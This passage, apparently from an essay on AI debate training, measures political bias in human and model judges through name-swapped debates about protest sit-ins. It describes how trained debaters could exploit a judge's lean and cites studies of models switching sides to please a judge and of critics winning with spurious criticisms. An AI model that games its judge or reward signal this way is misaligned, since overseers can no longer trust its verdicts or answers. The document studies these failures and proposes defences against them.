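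Another 1,600 people judge newly generated debates about the same cases. The difference between the versions is now 24 points among supporters of legal abortion and zero among opponents. The congeniality effect is still 12 points, but the version effect has risen from 4 to 12. In the masked debates, where readers cannot tell the causes apart, they let the sit-in continue 59% of the time when the hidden cause is keeping abortion legal and 51% when it is banning abortion. This 8-point gap matches the rise in the version effect, which probably occurred because the debaters made a better case for the protesters who want to keep abortion legal.

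Finally, a model judges the name-swapped debates. Each of the twenty cases provides four pairs of transcripts, one for each combination of speaking order and debaters' roles, making eighty pairs in all.

| Model's verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both sit-ins may continue | 34 |
| Police may clear both | 26 |
| Only the protest to keep abortion legal may continue | 16 |
| Only the protest to ban abortion may continue | 4 |

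The model lets the sit-in continue in 62.5% of the debates about keeping abortion legal and 47.5% of those about banning it, a gap of 15 points. On repeated transcripts it changes its verdict 8 times in 80, four times in each direction, so instability does not explain the gap. McNemar's statistic is (16 − 4)²/20 = 7.2. If the pairs were independent, a value at least this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Since four pairs come from each case, the researcher should confirm the result by comparing the twenty cases. If the two human camps were equally biased, subtracting the 4-point version effect found among people leaves a lean of about 11 points towards supporters of legal abortion.

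The human judges apply a double standard averaging 12 points, and the model probably shares the leaning of one camp. The debaters add an imbalance of about 8 points when they write freely. A developer who looked only at the model's verdicts on newly generated debates would have seen one large gap and could not have told how much of it came from the judge and how much from the debaters.

### When verdicts train the debaters

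If a developer uses this model judge to train debaters and rewards them for winning, what the debaters learn depends on whether they can choose which answer to defend.

If they can, a small lean in the judge can become an absolute rule in the trained system. When the protesters want abortion to stay legal, a debater wins 62.5% of the time by saying that they may continue. When the protesters want it banned, a debater wins 52.5% of the time by saying that the police may clear them. If every debate had these odds, a system that chose its answers only to win would always let the first group continue and always let the police clear the second. The judge treated the two protests differently in a quarter of the pairs, but the trained system would do so in all of them. If the same answer won more than half the time in both versions, the lean would not have this effect, although it could still shape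 the arguments.

If the developer assigns the answers, a debater can't gain by switching sides. If the judge gives one side a constant advantage, the debater also learns little from it, because every argument for that side gets the same bonus. The danger is that a debater might learn to use arguments that increase the advantage. For example, it might mention the protesters' cause in every sentence when the judge likes the cause, and speak only of "the group" when the judge doesn't. To test for this, researchers can remove references to the cause from some transcripts and see whether trained debaters lose more of their advantage than untrained ones.

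Models already adapt to what they know about a judge. In the 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own beliefs and asked the model which position it wanted to defend. The models changed sides far more often than they did without the description. Hiding the judge's politics from the debaters would help, but in a long training run they could still infer the judge's leanings from which arguments win.

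The evidence on whether training makes debaters exploit their judge is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing the task well. They contrast this with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training improved the answers but the critic also learned to win with spurious criticisms. Both experiments used mathematical reasoning, where researchers can detect exploitation by checking the judge's decisions against correct answers. Questions about sit-ins can't be checked this way, but developers could run a fixed set of mirrored debates at intervals during training. If the gap between the mirrored versions grows while the judge stays the same, the debaters are probably learning to exploit the judge's political bias. A steady gap would not rule out other tricks, such as jargon that works equally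 well for both sides.

Developers could also have the judge decide both the original transcript of each debate and its name-swapped copy, then reward the debater with the average result. In the example, permission would then earn 55% in both versions, so the debater would have a reason to give the same answer for both groups. This works only if the swap keeps the facts true. Averaging also prevents the system from treating the causes differently even where a good rule would, so the developer has to be confident that the cause is irrelevant.

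### Choosing judges for the right reason

A developer who found this gap might look for judges whose verdicts match more often, but selecting on that basis alone could reward a judge who gives the same verdict in every case. Suppose three human candidates judge many mirrored debates, along with some debates that the rule clearly settles. In half of the settled debates, a second entrance lets everyone in, so the sit-in may continue. In the other half, the protesters block the only way into an emergency room, so the police may clear the sit-in. The numbers are again invented, and they assume that the second and third candidates give the opposite of their considered verdict 10% of the time.

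| Candidate | Matched verdicts | Correct when the answer is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Lets police clear every sit-in | 100% | 50% |
| Applies the rule to everyone | 82% | 90% |
| Favours own side in one pair in five | 69% | 90% |

Choosing the candidate with the most matched verdicts would mean hiring the one who ignores the arguments. Debaters trained on that person's verdicts would learn that defending a sit-in always loses, whoever is protesting and whatever the facts. A judge who allowed every sit-in would teach them that defending one always wins. Measuring the net gap between versions would not catch either judge, because both have a gap of zero. A developer therefore needs to score judges on the clear cases as well, and to reject any who cannot respond to a relevant fact.

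The same mistake is easy to make with a model judge, because its strictness can depend on the examples in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that examples weighted towards acceptance made a model accept about 82% of answers on two sets of questions, 20 to 30 percentage points more than human consensus. Examples weighted equally far towards rejection did not make it stricter. A developer who tried dozens of prompts and kept the one with the most matched verdicts might have chosen the one that made the judge most lenient. If a judge accepts 97% of the answers to each version, at most 6% of its pairs can have mismatched verdicts, whatever its political leaning.

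Balancing a panel may be more practical than searching for unbiased individuals. In the worked example, a panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of legal abortion would, on average, let the sit-in continue 57% of the time in one version and 53% in the other. The 12-point congeniality effect cancels out, although the individual judges are as biased as before. If one randomly chosen member decides each debate, many verdicts will still depend on who is chosen. Having several members vote reduces this problem. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, the majority votes of three-person groups were correct 62.5% of the time after debate, up from 43%.

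A panel of model judges needs members that lean in different directions on the issue being debated, and the developer has to establish that they do by running mirrored debates on that issue. Adding more copies of the same model does not provide that balance. Carro and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they enlarged panels of model judges from three to seven, and when most members held the same mistaken belief, voting preserved the mistake.

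Human candidates who learn that matched verdicts get them hired can also remember their first answer and repeat it. Spreading the two versions over several weeks would make this harder. But identifying a moderately biased individual takes about a hundred pairs, and few people will read two hundred debates to qualify for a job. Developers will therefore usually have to balance a panel of human judges by their stated opinions and use the mirrored debates to test the panel as a whole.
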